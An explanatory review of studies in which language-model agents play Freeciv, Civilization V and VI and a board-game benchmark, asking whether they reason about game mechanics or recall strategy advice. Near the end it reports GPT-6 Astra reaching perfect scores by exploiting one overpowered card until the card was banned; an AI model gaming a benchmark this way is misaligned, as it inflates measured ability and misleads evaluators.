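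BaseLang, the simpler agent, follows the design of AutoGPT, an early program in which a language model plans and acts in a loop. Each unit is controlled by its own copy of the model, which has its own history and receives information about only the 5×5 square of tiles around the unit. No part of BaseLang covers the whole civilization. Before acting, each copy can look things up in a document about Freeciv.

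Mastaba adds an advisor, which is another copy of the model. The advisor receives national totals of units and cities and sends suggestions to all the other copies every turn. Mastaba also widens each unit's view to 15×15 tiles, summarised as nine blocks. Settlers, workers and explorers have their own prompts, with examples suited to their jobs.

Each agent played five full games on each of ten maps. Mastaba had a larger population, more military units and a higher score than BaseLang. In the games that Qi and colleagues illustrate, Mastaba had explored and settled more land by turn 113 than BaseLang had by turn 210.

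Both civilizations then came close to collapse when pirates invaded. The researchers explain that Freeciv sends pirates once a player's score passes a threshold, so Mastaba's faster growth brought them sooner, and in some games BaseLang survived longer. The date also seems to matter, since *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), which also runs Freeciv through CivRealm, reports that raids begin around turn 60 under the server's default settings. Survival time is a poor way to compare the two agents, because the better one may face a harder game. The ends of the published curves are also unreliable, because they come from a single game that outlasted the others.

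Qi and colleagues conclude that an agent in this game needs a hierarchy. Their comparison of Mastaba with BaseLang doesn't isolate the effect of the hierarchy, because Mastaba differs in its advisor, its wider view and its specialised prompts, any of which could have produced much of the improvement.

Using ten maps makes it less likely that Mastaba's lead was due to a quirk of one map, but it doesn't show whether the agent was recalling strategies or reasoning. A breakdown by map would at least have shown how much the terrain affected each agent, but the published curves combine all 50 games.

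The agents' database could hold stored experiences as well as the Freeciv document, and the paper also doesn't make clear whether those experiences carried over from one game to the next. If they did, the fifth game on a map was not entirely new to the agents.

The agents' weak play doesn't show that they lacked the relevant knowledge, so poor results are as hard to interpret as good ones. Qi and colleagues attribute the weak play to poor grounding, meaning that the model had extensive knowledge but could not apply it to the current position. Mastaba expanded only moderately and did not prepare for the pirates. An agent could recall good advice about expansion and pirates and still play this way if it misjudged which problem was urgent, or if its units did not act on the advisor's suggestions.

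### Which changes the experiments tested

Of the changes that are supposed to make agents reason, the experiments used some and left out the most informative.

| Change | Use in the reported experiments | Comparison that is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Random maps | Mini-game instances and ten maps for the full game | The same agent on training maps and held-out maps |
| Number of units | Different numbers in many mini-games | The same agent with familiar and unfamiliar numbers |
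| Number of players | No planned variation, though players can appear or disappear during a full game | The same agent with few players and many |
| Modified rulesets | None | The same agent before and after a rule change |

Each difficulty band had its own agent, so comparing the bands doesn't test whether one agent can handle varied forces. A lower success rate on hard battles could simply reflect their difficulty. A more useful experiment would take the agent trained on easy battles, where it usually outnumbers the enemy, and test it on hard ones, where the enemy has up to twice as many units. It would also need an agent trained on hard battles, to show how much of any drop in success was unavoidable.

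Qi and colleagues could have run most of these comparisons with the tools they built. With 10,000 instances of each mini-game, they could have trained on 8,000 and tested on the other 2,000. CivRealm also allows edited rulesets, though these take more care because the change has to make familiar strategies less effective without making the game unwinnable.

In the CivRealm experiments, a common reinforcement-learning method learned some short tasks in Freeciv but did poorly at the full game, and agents built on GPT-3.5-turbo were weak players. *Terra Nova* (2025), which introduces an environment resembling *Civilization V*, describes the CivRealm study as focused mainly on mini-games. Whether any of the agents reasoned about the game's mechanics remains unknown, because no experiment tested them in situations where recall and reasoning would lead to different moves.

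### Newer models in the same environment

*DSGBench* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested six language models on six strategy games, using CivRealm for the Civilization games. The models were GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V2.5 and two sizes of Llama 3.1, all well behind the best models of late 2026. Each model played ten matches in each of three Freeciv scenarios, which differed only in their maps.

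Tang and colleagues' strategic planning score combines results from Civilization, *StarCraft II*, *Diplomacy* and *Stratego*. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 72.88, GPT-4o 54.59, GPT-3.5-turbo 32.94 and the smaller Llama model zero. Tang and colleagues credit Gemini's 72.88 to Civilization, but they give no separate score for Freeciv, so these results don't show that newer models have become much better at it. Gemini might have earned its lead mostly in the other games.

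Even a separate score would be weak evidence of reasoning. The Freeciv measures for strategic planning are economic growth, the rate of founding cities, research progress, the share of land settled and military growth. An agent that follows the standard advice to expand will do well on several of these. If settlers became so expensive that expanding was a mistake, an agent that correctly stopped would lose points.

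DSGBench also scores "adaptive learning", defined as the ability to improve through experience and feedback. In Freeciv, it measures this by the win rate and the proportion of attempted actions that succeed. Neither measure compares an agent's early play with its later play, or its play in familiar conditions with its play in new ones, so a model could score well without adapting.

The prompts include some strategic advice. Tang and colleagues took their Civilization prompts from CivRealm, and the one they print describes the model as a professional Freeciv player. In its worked example, an advisor says, "Cities should build more Settlers." A model that expands rapidly after reading this may be following the prompt rather than recalling a strategy guide or working out the benefits of expansion. To test a model under rules that make settlers require more resources, a researcher would first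 have to remove this line.

One of the printed decisions shows how general such reasoning can be. At the start of the game, before the player has any cities, a settlers unit is on a hill with coal. The model considers founding a city there but moves the unit east to look for a site that is safer and closer to resources. Its explanation doesn't mention what the player loses by waiting, which the tile-turn calculation in the first section would count. Moving might still have been the right choice, but the explanation would fit almost any hill on any map, regardless of how much production settlers required.

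DSGBench gets some details of the game wrong. It describes hexagonal tiles and victory through votes in the United Nations, and it states that CivRealm uses Unciv, an open-source remake of *Civilization V*. CivRealm runs Freeciv, with square tiles and victory by conquest, spacecraft or final score. These errors probably didn't affect the matches, since the software enforced the real rules, but they make the description a poor guide to what the models faced. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they used a limited range of scenarios and don't yet know how far their findings extend to new games.

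Later work has used CivRealm for other purposes. *SAGA* (2026) ran it with a newer model, Doubao-Seed-1.8, and rebuilt Mastaba as one of several agents for comparison. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, built-in AIs play every game under the classic ruleset, and language models only forecast what will happen.

*CivBench* (2026) uses *Civilization VI* rather than Freeciv, partly because its mechanics are richer and better documented, which helps in studying the gap between what an agent knows and what it does. Thinner documentation would make it easier to separate reasoning from recall. Freeciv offers less of this advantage than its relative obscurity suggests, because much of the advice written for *Civilization II* also applies to it.

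## Carrying lessons from one game to the next

An agent that plays several games can save material such as notes, a database of past positions or a program from each one. Suppose pirates destroy its cities. It might record that they landed on the beach east of the capital, which is useful only on that map. It might record that raids begin around turn 60, which holds on any map with the same server settings. Or it might record that frontier cities need walls, which is good advice in most games. If the agent then does better on the same map, any of these notes could be the reason.

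### How SAGA plays and learns

SAGA, a system from June 2026, uses several copies of one language model to handle different parts of a Freeciv game. It has four main steps during play and a fifth between games.

Ordinary code first turns map coordinates into sentences. The description for a settlers unit might place Rome seven tiles south and a village two tiles north-east. The code labels anything under three tiles away as close, anything from three to nine as medium, and the rest as far. Every unit also gets the direction of its nearest friendly city, however distant, so that settlers in unexplored land still have a reference point.

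SAGA's planner then decides what the civilization should do this turn. It starts from a short digest instead of the full state of the game, and can request more detail through three tools, which cover the cities' output, the army and research. For instance, it looks up its cities' production history only when it is about to decide what they should build.

The planner writes separate instructions for six kinds of controller, which handle technology, government, diplomacy, cities, civilian units and military units. A city's controller receives only the instructions for cities, so it is less likely to abandon a half-finished library when an enemy lands elsewhere. Each controller chooses from the legal actions, and the software prompts it again if its choice is illegal.

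Every six turns, one copy of the model reviews the log and marks each short-term goal as completed, in progress or failed. Another copy sets new goals and an overall posture, such as expansion or survival. Losing a city or seeing more enemy units can trigger this review early.

When the game ends, another copy of the model reads a condensed record and writes a post-mortem that traces the result to particular decisions. *SAGA* gives the example "technology disadvantage caused the military collapse at turn 107". Before the next game, the model reads up to four of the latest post-mortems and rewrites a strategy document, which the goal-setter consults throughout that game. The model never changes, so everything SAGA learns from a game is in this text.

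However, SAGA starts its first game with strategic advice that the researchers wrote into its prompts. A settlers unit at least four tiles from the nearest city must found a new one on any acceptable tile, and a unit that has wandered for five turns must do so regardless. Following these rules is strategy recall, using a strategy the researchers supplied. If a new ruleset let cities work a much wider area, four tiles might be too close, but the prompt would still require a city there.

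### SAGA against five other agents

The SAGA team compared SAGA with five other language-model agents on CivRealm. All six used Doubao-Seed-1.8 and played ten games each without lessons from earlier games. Every game used the same small map (seed 2025, 23×23 tiles), had two built-in AI opponents, and ended by turn 150. The figures below are averages ± standard deviations.

| Agent | Final score | Buildings |
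|---|---|---|
| SAGA | 60.7 ± 14.0 | 16.3 ± 10.5 |
| CoS | 47.8 ± 20.3 | 7.5 ± 5.6 |
| HIMA | 43.7 ± 22.3 | 3.2 ± 2.3 |
| Optimus-2 | 41.5 ± 10.1 | 1.9 ± 1.8 |
| Mastaba | 39.0 ± 14.2 | 2.3 ± 2.6 |
| EpicStar | 35.4 ± 21.5 | 4.1 ± 5.2 |

SAGA's lead in buildings is statistically significant against all five rivals. Its lead in score is significant against three of them, but could be due to chance against CoS and HIMA. Scores vary a lot between games even on a fixed map, because combat and barbarian raids involve luck.

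Removing parts of SAGA lowered its score considerably. Without the tools it averaged 30.9, worse than any rival. Without the sentences about the map it averaged 45.3, and without short-term goals 45.1. The version without goals also researched fewer than half as many technologies, because it kept dropping research before finishing it.

With GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model, SAGA averaged 51.2 over five games, higher than any rival scored with the stronger model. This suggests that the agent setup mattered at least as much as the choice between these two models. A high score in this experiment is therefore weak evidence about how well the underlying model understands Freeciv.

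The rivals may be better than these results suggest. Most were designed for other games, such as *StarCraft II* and *Minecraft*, and the SAGA team had to rebuild them. Even Mastaba changed in the rebuild. Qi and colleagues gave each unit its own view of the land, but the rebuilt version sends every controller the same message.

### Five games on the same map

To test learning between games, the team gave all six agents the system of post-mortems and strategy documents and had each play five games in a row. SAGA rose from 57 in its first game to 90 in its fifth. HIMA rose from 31 to 81 and CoS from 35 to 80, while EpicStar fell from 23 to 17.

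The ten earlier games without lessons give a rough idea of how much of this could be luck. SAGA averaged 60.7 in them and scored above 71.5 only about a quarter of the time, so 90 is unusually high. HIMA and CoS also finished far above their usual range, but each scored about 13 points below its own average in its first game, so some of their improvement would probably have happened without the lessons. The rivals' scores also rose and fell between the first game and the fifth. The lessons probably helped on this map, but five more games without lessons, run alongside these, would have been a better comparison.

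All five games used map seed 2025, so each agent was replaying the map that its lessons came from.

The team then repeated the five-game test with SAGA on four map seeds. On each one, SAGA did better in the fifth game than in the first on score, military strength, cities and buildings. Each map had its own series of five games, and the paper describes no trial in which SAGA took lessons from one map to another. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether the lessons transfer to structurally different maps, though *SAGA* presents the results as evidence that they do. The results suggest that SAGA's method of writing lessons works on more than one map, but the lessons from one map might still be useless on another.

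Some of the lessons look general. After one poor game, for example, the post-mortem recommended prioritising infrastructure in core cities. Others may have been more specific to particular maps. The team says it retrieves six past experiences partly because fewer than four often missed counter-strategies for specific map seeds, so it evidently expected some of SAGA's memory to be about individual maps. The post-mortem instructions also include a question about safe land that the agent failed to settle, and the answer could easily be a location.

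A lesson can depend on the map even if it doesn't mention a specific location. For example, building more soldiers early makes sense when a hostile neighbour starts nearby, but it wastes production on an island.

Comparing only the first and fifth games can also miss the changes in between. The team ran another series with GPT-4o-mini on seed 2029, a poor map of desert, swamp and ocean. SAGA scored 31, 37, 61, 37 and 35. Its fifth score was only four points higher than its first, and 26 lower than its third. The team attributes this to the weak model being unable to follow the post-mortems' good advice. The 61 might also have been luck, given how much scores vary.

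### Trying the lessons on another map

A direct test of transfer would need three average scores on a map that SAGA had not played before. Let *N* be the score with no lessons, *O* the score with lessons from other maps, and *S* the score with lessons from repeated play on this map. The share of the benefit that carries over is then

transfer = (*O* − *N*) / (*S* − *N*).

SAGA's first and fifth scores on seed 2025 give *N* = 57 and *S* = 90. If lessons from other maps raised the score to 84, the transfer would be 27/33, about 82%, and most of what SAGA had learned would be useful elsewhere. If they raised it to only 60, the transfer would be 3/33, about 9%, and most of the gain would depend on knowing the map. Lessons that made play worse would give a negative number. The 84 and 60 are invented, because nobody has published this comparison for SAGA.

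The published rise from 57 to 90 is evidence that an agent can use written notes to improve at a game it is about to replay. HIMA and CoS also improved, which suggests that this ability doesn't depend on SAGA's particular design. But the rise doesn't show how much of the improvement would transfer to a game the agent hasn't played, which could be anything from none to all of it.

High transfer would not show whether SAGA reasons about mechanics, because the rules were the same in every game. A harder test would make settlers use up more citizens and have SAGA play several games under the new rule, starting with its old notes. An agent that understood why the old advice had worked should revise that advice quickly, perhaps before its first loss.

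### Lessons written as a program

A coding agent can instead store what it learns in a program that plays the game. In experiments published in September 2026, researchers gave coding agents a description of a game, a way to observe and act in it, and an empty file. Each agent worked alone in one session, playing the game and testing and rewriting its program. The researchers then froze the program and scored it on hidden games, which it played without help from a language model.

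In *StarCraft II*, the agents produced programs that beat every built-in AI that plays by the normal rules. Programs from the newest generation of models also beat the strongest of the built-in AIs that cheat. In Civilization, some programs won complete games by conquest.

As a control, some agents had to write a program without being able to play the game, so they could use what their model had learned about strategy in training but could not learn from practice. Access to the game raised success on the hidden games by between 10 and 78 percentage points. Recalled advice alone therefore can't explain the programs' success, although practice mattered far more in some cases than in others.

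Hidden games also make it harder for a program to succeed by memorising its practice games. Several agents risked relying on memorisation, apparently without noticing, because their final check often re-ran an unchanged program on games it had already played. To see whether this mattered, the researchers paused some sessions and split each into two copies. One copy kept checking its program against the same games, while the other received new games of the same kind.

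Nine of the twelve Claude Fable 5 pairs finished, and in all nine the copy with fresh games wrote the better program, by an average of 12.4 percentage points. Claude Opus 5 showed no clear benefit, possibly because most of its programs already had nearly perfect scores when the sessions split. Claude Sonnet 5 also showed no clear benefit, and some of its copies never used the games provided for checking. The experiment is evidence that reusing practice games can hold an agent back, but it covered only one game, so it can't show how often this happens.

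A hidden game may still use a familiar map. A new seed may change the terrain or only the luck in combat, and a conquest victory looks the same either way. New games of the same kind also don't test a program against unfamiliar opponents or rules. The Civilization wins therefore show that the agents can learn to write a competent player, but not how well that player would do under different conditions.

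One advantage of programs over SAGA's notes for answering this question is that researchers can read exactly what a program does. Fixed coordinates in the code would suggest that the agent had memorised the map. A program could adapt to a change in the number of citizens needed for settlers only if it looked that number up instead of hard-coding the usual one.

Improvements to the setup around a language model may also fail to carry over to new games. EconoTimes' *AI Models Improved Agent Harnesses but Not Reliably on Unfamiliar Games* (2026) describes a study in which researchers from Amazon, TU Dresden and Universität Hannover had language models revise agent setups for ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small interactive games. The revised setups did better on the games used for development. On held-out games the average gain was 2.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval of −1.44 to 7.35, so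 the revisions may not have helped on those games.

### Learning from practice in a board game

*Earthborne Rangers* is a fairly obscure card-based board game in which a player explores a wilderness and completes objectives. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* uses it to measure learning from practice. A model plays the opening part of the game ten times and can take notes. Its score is the number of objectives, out of 21, that it completes in the better of the last two playthroughs.

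Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported the first results, in which GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to improve even over 30 playthroughs. They tried few of the available decks of cards and kept making the same tactical mistakes. With a strategy guide, the models completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, so part of the problem was that they had trouble applying good advice, as GPT-4o-mini did in SAGA. A more detailed guide later had a larger effect.

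That was in July 2026, and newer models have done much better. To measure how much of a score comes from practice, Epoch AI also runs each model for two playthroughs, both of which count. The usual score minus this one is the gain from the eight practice playthroughs. In July the gain was zero or negative. By October, in one version of the test, it was five objectives for Claude Opus 5.5 and two or three for other leading models. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 improve substantially over ten playthroughs.

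Unlike SAGA's five-game test, the board game has a two-playthrough control, but it shares another of that test's limitations. Every playthrough covers the same opening with the same 21 objectives, so a model can improve by learning where the objectives are as well as by learning to play well. An outside audit in July found that models often filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes instead of long-term strategy, and that they left contradictions in the notes uncorrected.

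GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in over half its attempts by exploiting a single overpowered card, according to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a profile of one of the benchmark's researchers. Epoch AI has since banned the card, in effect a small change to the rules. The ban made no significant difference to several other leading models, none of which had worked out how to exploit the card fully. A steady score after a rule change can therefore mean either that an agent adapted or that it had never learned the trick the change removed.

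## Civilization V: language models as strategists in eight-player games

In Freeciv, Mastaba had to both plan for a whole civilization and choose every unit's moves, so its weak results could have come from poor planning or poor execution. *Vox Deorum* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) separates these two jobs in *Civilization V*. In its system of the same name, a language model sets the strategy and the game's built-in AI moves the units.

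### Vox Deorum

The system runs on Vox Populi, a fan-made modification that expands the game's rules and improves its built-in AI. That AI has a strategic part, which sets priorities, and a tactical part, which searches for moves that fit them. Vox Deorum replaces only the strategic part.

After each of its turns, the language model receives a report on its cities, armies, rivals and recent events. It then chooses the next technology, the next policy (a lasting bonus that a civilization unlocks with culture) and the type of victory to aim for. A domination victory requires control of every original capital, a science victory requires a spaceship, a culture victory requires enough tourism to influence every other civilization, and a diplomatic victory requires enough delegates to be elected world leader.

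The model also picks economic and military strategies from a list. Each strategy changes the numerical weights that guide the tactical search. The "LosingMoney" strategy, for example, makes the AI less likely to expand its army and more likely to construct buildings that earn gold.

Chen and colleagues tested two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-4.6, in an experiment of 2,327 complete games. Each game had four civilizations on a tiny map, and the built-in AI controlled three of them. The fourth civilization's strategist was GPT-OSS in 983 games, GLM in 425 and the built-in strategist in 919.

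Adjusted for the civilization each player received, GPT-OSS's win rate was 2.7 percentage points lower than the built-in strategist's, and GLM's was 1.6 points lower. Both differences could be due to chance. Playing as Songhai had a much larger effect, raising the win rate about 32 points above the average. All three strategists had survival rates of around 97%, whereas Mastaba came close to collapse in Freeciv.

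But the models won in different ways. GPT-OSS's share of domination victories was about 32 points higher than the built-in strategist's, and its share of culture victories was about 23 points lower. GLM's mix of victories did not differ significantly from the built-in strategist's.

Equal win rates could mean that the models plan as well as the built-in AI, or that the tactical part decides most games, whatever the plan. The shift towards domination shows that GPT-OSS's choices affected how its games ended, but the experiment included no deliberately bad strategist to show how much strategy matters for winning.

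### Eight players and a null agent

The follow-up, *CivBench*, came out in April 2026 and includes such a player. (A different *CivBench*, from September 2026, uses *Civilization VI*.) John Chen and three colleagues ran 307 eight-player games using seven language models. One was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the other six had openly available weights: GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-4.7, Qwen 3.5, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.5. All seven are well behind the best models of late 2026.

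The team assigned civilizations at random. Every game used the default rules and the same map script, which generates Earth-like worlds and is popular with Vox Populi players. In most games, language models controlled six of the eight civilizations and the built-in AI controlled the other two.

The models had finer control than in the first study. They could set 34 weights directly, including ones for settling new cities, earning gold and taking risks in battle. They could also adjust their attitude to each rival on a scale from −100 to 100.

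The *null agent* is a deliberately bad strategist. It holds every strategic weight at its baseline and picks technologies and policies at random, while the usual tactical AI moves its units. Its results give an estimate of how well a civilization does with almost no strategy. The team ran 50 games with four null agents against four built-in AIs, and another 194 games with only built-in AIs.

### Estimating who is winning

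An eight-player game has one winner, so its final result gives very little information about the other seven players. On every turn, *CivBench* estimates each player's chance of winning, to get more information from each game.

The simplest estimate would use the game's displayed score, but this favours large empires. According to the formula that players worked out in *how is the score calculated in civilization 5*, the original game awards points for cities, population, land, wonders and technologies, but none for policies. Each captured city adds to the first three. A small civilization can have a low score even when it is close to a culture victory.

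Games between built-in AIs show how large this effect is. L. Vern's *650 AI Game 4UC Stats / Analysis* covers 650 eight-player games played with an add-on that gives each civilization extra unique features. Arabia and Songhai each won about 21% of their games, but Arabia won mostly through culture, averaging 14% of the land and a score of 1,568, while Songhai won mostly through domination, averaging 41% of the land and a score of 3,506.

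A later post in *650 AI Game 4UC Stats / Analysis* reports that, among winners, score correlated positively with domination victories (0.71) and negatively with culture victories (−0.30). When the calculation included losers, score correlated positively with every type of victory, so it is still useful. But ranking players by score would underrate those who win without conquering.

*CivBench* therefore uses 23 measures of a player's position, such as research output, tourism, cities, votes and military strength. The team trained several statistical models to predict the eventual winner from these measures, and chose a small neural network that considers all the players together. The network gives each player *i* a number *uᵢ* for the strength of its position, then converts these numbers into chances that add up to 1:

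*pᵢ* = exp(*uᵢ*) / Σⱼ exp(*uⱼ*).

If all eight players have the same *u*, each has a 12.5% chance. If one player's *u* is one point higher than everyone else's, its chance rises to 28%.

The team measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen position of an eventual winner above a randomly chosen position of a loser. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In the ordinary test, the training and test games came from the same mixture. In the harder test, the researchers separated games with language models from games without them, to see whether a method trained on one kind also worked on the other.

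| Method | AUC, mixed games | AUC, kinds of game separated |
|---|---|---|
| In-game score | 0.825 | 0.813 |
| Logistic regression | 0.841 | 0.828 |
| Decision trees (XGBoost) | 0.856 | 0.840 |
| Chosen network | 0.865 | 0.844 |

The difference between the columns is the estimator's generalisation gap. The network lost 0.021 and the simple score lost 0.012, so some of what the network learned was specific to one kind of player. The network was still the most accurate of the four methods in the table, although another network the team tried did slightly better in the harder test (0.846). Predictions were better late in the game than early on.

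The network handles war poorly. When the researchers scrambled its military measures, its predictions became only slightly less accurate, even for domination victories. They suggest that the in-game score already captures most of a conqueror's advantage, and that data from a single turn can't show whether a campaign is gaining or losing ground.

### From chances to ratings

To summarise a game, the researchers average each player's chances over all the turns, giving later turns more weight. Suppose a player has a 10% chance a quarter of the way through and a 30% chance three-quarters of the way through. With weights of 0.25 and 0.75, its average is 25%. They then divide this by the strongest player's average, so if that average is 50%, the first player has a relative standing of 0.5.

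In 146 of the 551 games (27%), the strongest player by this measure did not win, so the researchers corrected the standings to put the actual winner first. Leaving out this correction hardly changed the final ranking. The researchers also adjusted for the strengths of different civilizations, because random assignment had not given every strategist an equally good set. Without that adjustment, some strategists would have moved two or three places in the ranking.

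The ratings come from a Bradley–Terry model, which finds the set of ratings that best explains who finished above whom. On the usual Elo scale, the probability that player *i* does better than player *j* is

P(*i* above *j*) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*Rⱼ* − *Rᵢ*)/400)),

where *R* is a rating. Two players with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of finishing above the other.

The built-in AI is rated 1500 and the null agent 1339, so by this formula the built-in AI would do better about 72% of the time. This suggests that strategy matters a good deal in this environment, and that tying with the built-in AI is an achievement for a model with only a short prompt. But the null agent would still come out ahead about 28% of the time, because it has the same tactical AI.

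All the language models rated above the null agent, so their choices were better than random ones. They could have achieved this without reasoning about the game's mechanics, for example by recalling a sensible order for researching technologies. A more informative comparison would be a player that follows a fixed plan from a strategy guide in every game, whatever its position. If that player also rated around 1500, recalled advice would be enough to explain the models' ratings.

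### Briefings helped some models and hurt another

Each language model played in two setups. In the simple setup, it read the full report on its cities, armies and recent events. In the briefed setup, copies of GPT-OSS-120B summarised the report first, and the playing model could set the focus of the summaries. The copies' instructions were to stick to facts and never recommend an action.

| Strategist | Simple setup | Briefed setup | Change |
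|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 1436 | 1503 | +67 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 1421 | 1496 | +75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1497 | 1398 | −99 |

No model clearly beat the built-in AI overall. Kimi with briefings had the highest rating of any model, but its three-point lead over the built-in AI is far too small to be significant. Sonnet without briefings, Qwen with briefings and MiniMax with briefings (rated 1491) were also statistically tied with the built-in AI.

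Sonnet rated 61 points above Kimi in the simple setup but 105 points below it in the briefed one. As with SAGA, the agent setup affects ratings so much that a single rating is weak evidence about the underlying model.

*CivBench* doesn't establish why the effects differ. A summary by a weaker model might leave out details that Sonnet could have used, as well as details that would have distracted Kimi. Kimi and Qwen may have benefited because they gave their briefers many instructions, but Sonnet also gave many and got worse.

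Sonnet's ratings are also less certain than the others. It played only 28 games in each setup, compared with 167 for Kimi, because the team had a limited budget and Sonnet cost about $50 a game in the simple setup. Some ratings took 50 to 60 games to settle. Qwen's rating in the simple setup, for example, started at around 1550 and later fell to about 1425. Sonnet's rating in the simple setup settled within 20 games, which makes that rating somewhat more trustworthy.

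### What the games varied

Memorised maps can't explain much of these results. The agents had no memory of earlier games, the map script generates new worlds, and the tactical AI decided where units went. Playing random civilizations also made it harder to succeed with a single memorised plan, since each civilization has its own strengths.

The number of players and the rules never changed, however. *Civilization V* came out in 2010, so the models' training data probably included a great deal of advice about it. The Vox Populi modification changes many of the original rules, so some of that advice may be wrong for it, but it has its own guides and forums. Nobody compared the same model's choices with and without Vox Populi, so the experiments have no familiar and unfamiliar conditions from which to calculate a generalisation gap.

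The models are probably less familiar with the environment's numerical weights. Human players don't normally see these numbers, so few strategy guides explain what happens when a player sets the weight for offence to 75. *CivBench* reports that the models often made a small change, observed its effect and then went further. This would be a sensible way to learn an unfamiliar mechanism, but the paper mentions it only in passing and doesn't measure whether it improved play.

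### Fixed preferences for one way of winning

The goals the models chose are the best evidence about habit. Sonnet pursued a science victory for 65% of game time in the simple setup and 78% in the briefed one. An even split between the four goals would give 25%. MiniMax mostly divided its time between culture and domination, and GPT-OSS with briefings spent 52% of its time on diplomacy.

Sonnet's two setups played in the same 28 games, and both committed heavily to science in nearly 90% of them. Only one player can launch the first spaceship, so each setup reduced the other's chances.

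A science victory also suits some civilizations better than others. In L. Vern's games, the Inca won 18 of their 20 victories through science, while Arabia won 20 of its 24 through culture and the Netherlands won 17 of its 22 through diplomacy. These results partly reflect the built-in AI's leanings, so they are only a rough guide to which goal is best, but a player that adapts its goal to its civilization should probably aim for science more often as the Inca than as Arabia. *CivBench* doesn't break down Sonnet's goals by civilization, and 28 games would be too few to do it well with 43 civilizations to draw from.

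Science may also be a reasonable default. In the logistic regression, how many technologies a player was behind the leader had the largest weight of any measure. Research helps with every kind of victory, and aiming at science is one way to get more of it. Sonnet's rating of 1497 in the simple setup suggests that its habit wasn't disastrous.

Each model also had its own pattern of switching goals. There are twelve possible switches between the four goals, such as from culture to domination, and the researchers counted how often each strategist made each one. The same model's patterns with and without briefings had an average correlation of 0.76, compared with 0.07 for pairs of different models. The pattern therefore depended much more on the model than on whether it had briefings.

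Part of the 0.76 follows from the goals themselves, since a model that spends most of its time on science will mostly switch from science to something else and back. The two setups of a model also played in the same games, so they always met the same opponents. Sharing games can't explain the whole difference, because different models often shared games too and their patterns were still almost unrelated.

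Most models changed goals between two and six times a game, compared with about 20 for the built-in AI. They usually switched when their estimated chance of winning was already below 12.5%, so they seem to have abandoned goals after they went badly instead of switching early to more promising ones. Chen and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the first study, where GLM changed its strategies about 14 times per 100 turns, against 52 for the built-in AI. The models also sometimes chose a strategy meant for winning wars while they were losing one.

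### Recall or preference

The habit could be strategy recall. If Sonnet's training text included a lot of advice that science is a dependable way to win, it might follow that advice in most games. This would explain why its goal stayed much the same across random maps and civilizations, and why it would pursue science even with a direct competitor in the game.

But all seven models were probably trained on much of the same advice, and they favoured different goals. If they were just repeating the most common recommendation, they should have agreed more. Their developers later train them further in different ways, which might give each model a stable preference, such as for peaceful development or conquest, that has little to do with *Civilization V*.

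*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) found stable differences of this kind in a much simpler game, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. The researchers varied the chance that a match would end after each round. When this chance was 75%, players had little time to benefit from cooperation, and Google's Gemini model stopped cooperating. OpenAI's model continued to cooperate after rounds in which both players had done so, as it did in longer matches. This makes a stable preference more plausible, but people have written a great deal about that game, so recall could have contributed there as well.

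Recall and preference may not be fully separate. A model's general preference could come from its training text, or the model could recall the advice that best suits its preference.

Each turn's report includes the strategy the model chose last time and its reasons, which adds a further complication. In Chen and colleagues' example, a model playing as Poland on turn 12 reads its earlier note that its culture strategy is "executing perfectly", decides to change nothing, and repeats the phrase. The prompt tells the model to avoid wishful thinking and be willing to change course, but it also says that no change is necessary.

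An early choice can therefore persist simply because the model keeps approving it. This could explain much of the consistency within a game, but not why Sonnet kept choosing science across games, since it carried nothing over from one to the next.

Poland's culture strategy also shows how hard it is to identify reasoning from a single explanation. The model's stated reason is that Poland gets free policies, which the prompt lists among its special abilities, and that culture would speed up the first of them. This is relevant, and 14 of Poland's 22 victories in L. Vern's games were cultural. But the model might have worked out the strategy from the prompt or repeated training text that said Poland is good at culture.

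### Replaying identical saved games

In an ordinary game, two models soon face different positions, partly because of their own earlier choices. If one is aiming for science on turn 200 and the other for domination, they may have different preferences, or both may be responding sensibly to different situations. *CivBench* proposes loading identical saved games for a more controlled comparison.

The software already allows something close to this. A language model can take over a civilization in the middle of a saved game, according to johnchen, in *[Beta] Vox Deorum 0.6.3*, a release post for players. Researchers could ask each model many times for its goal in the same position without playing the rest of the game.

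Researchers could also edit the note about the previous strategy. Suppose a saved game contains a note that recommends science, but the civilization is close to a culture victory and far behind in research. The table below shows which goal a model would choose if each influence alone determined its choice.

| Version of the saved game | Repeats its last choice | Always favours science | Responds to the position |
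|---|---|---|---|
| Original note, which recommends science | Science | Science | Culture |
| Note changed to recommend diplomacy | Diplomacy | Science | Culture |
| Note removed | No clear prediction | Science | Culture |

Real models would probably show a mixture of these patterns. For example, if Sonnet chose science in 90% of trials with the original note and 30% without it, much of its apparent commitment would come from reading its own earlier decisions.

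Researchers would also need to know which goal was best in each position. They could have the built-in AI play out the same saved game many times with each of the four goals and compare the win rates. They could then tell whether a model favours science even where it rarely wins, which is a mistake, or only where it often wins, which may just be good play.

Offering Sonnet similar goals in an unfamiliar game, for which no advice exists, could help show whether it chooses science because it recalls *Civilization* strategy or because it has a stable preference. If it still favoured research, the habit would look like a general preference; otherwise, the habit would more likely depend on what Sonnet had read about *Civilization*. Replaying saved games would not separate the two explanations, because both predict that Sonnet will choose science whatever the position.

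## Civilization VI: what agents know and what they do

Language models received a full report every turn in the *Civilization V* experiments, but agents have to ask for most of their information in a *Civilization VI* benchmark from September 2026, also called *CivBench*. Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues designed it to compare what an agent knows with what it does. An agent might lose to a rival's religion because it doesn't know that religion can win the game, because it can't work out a response, or because it never looked.

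### Seventy-six tools and a playbook

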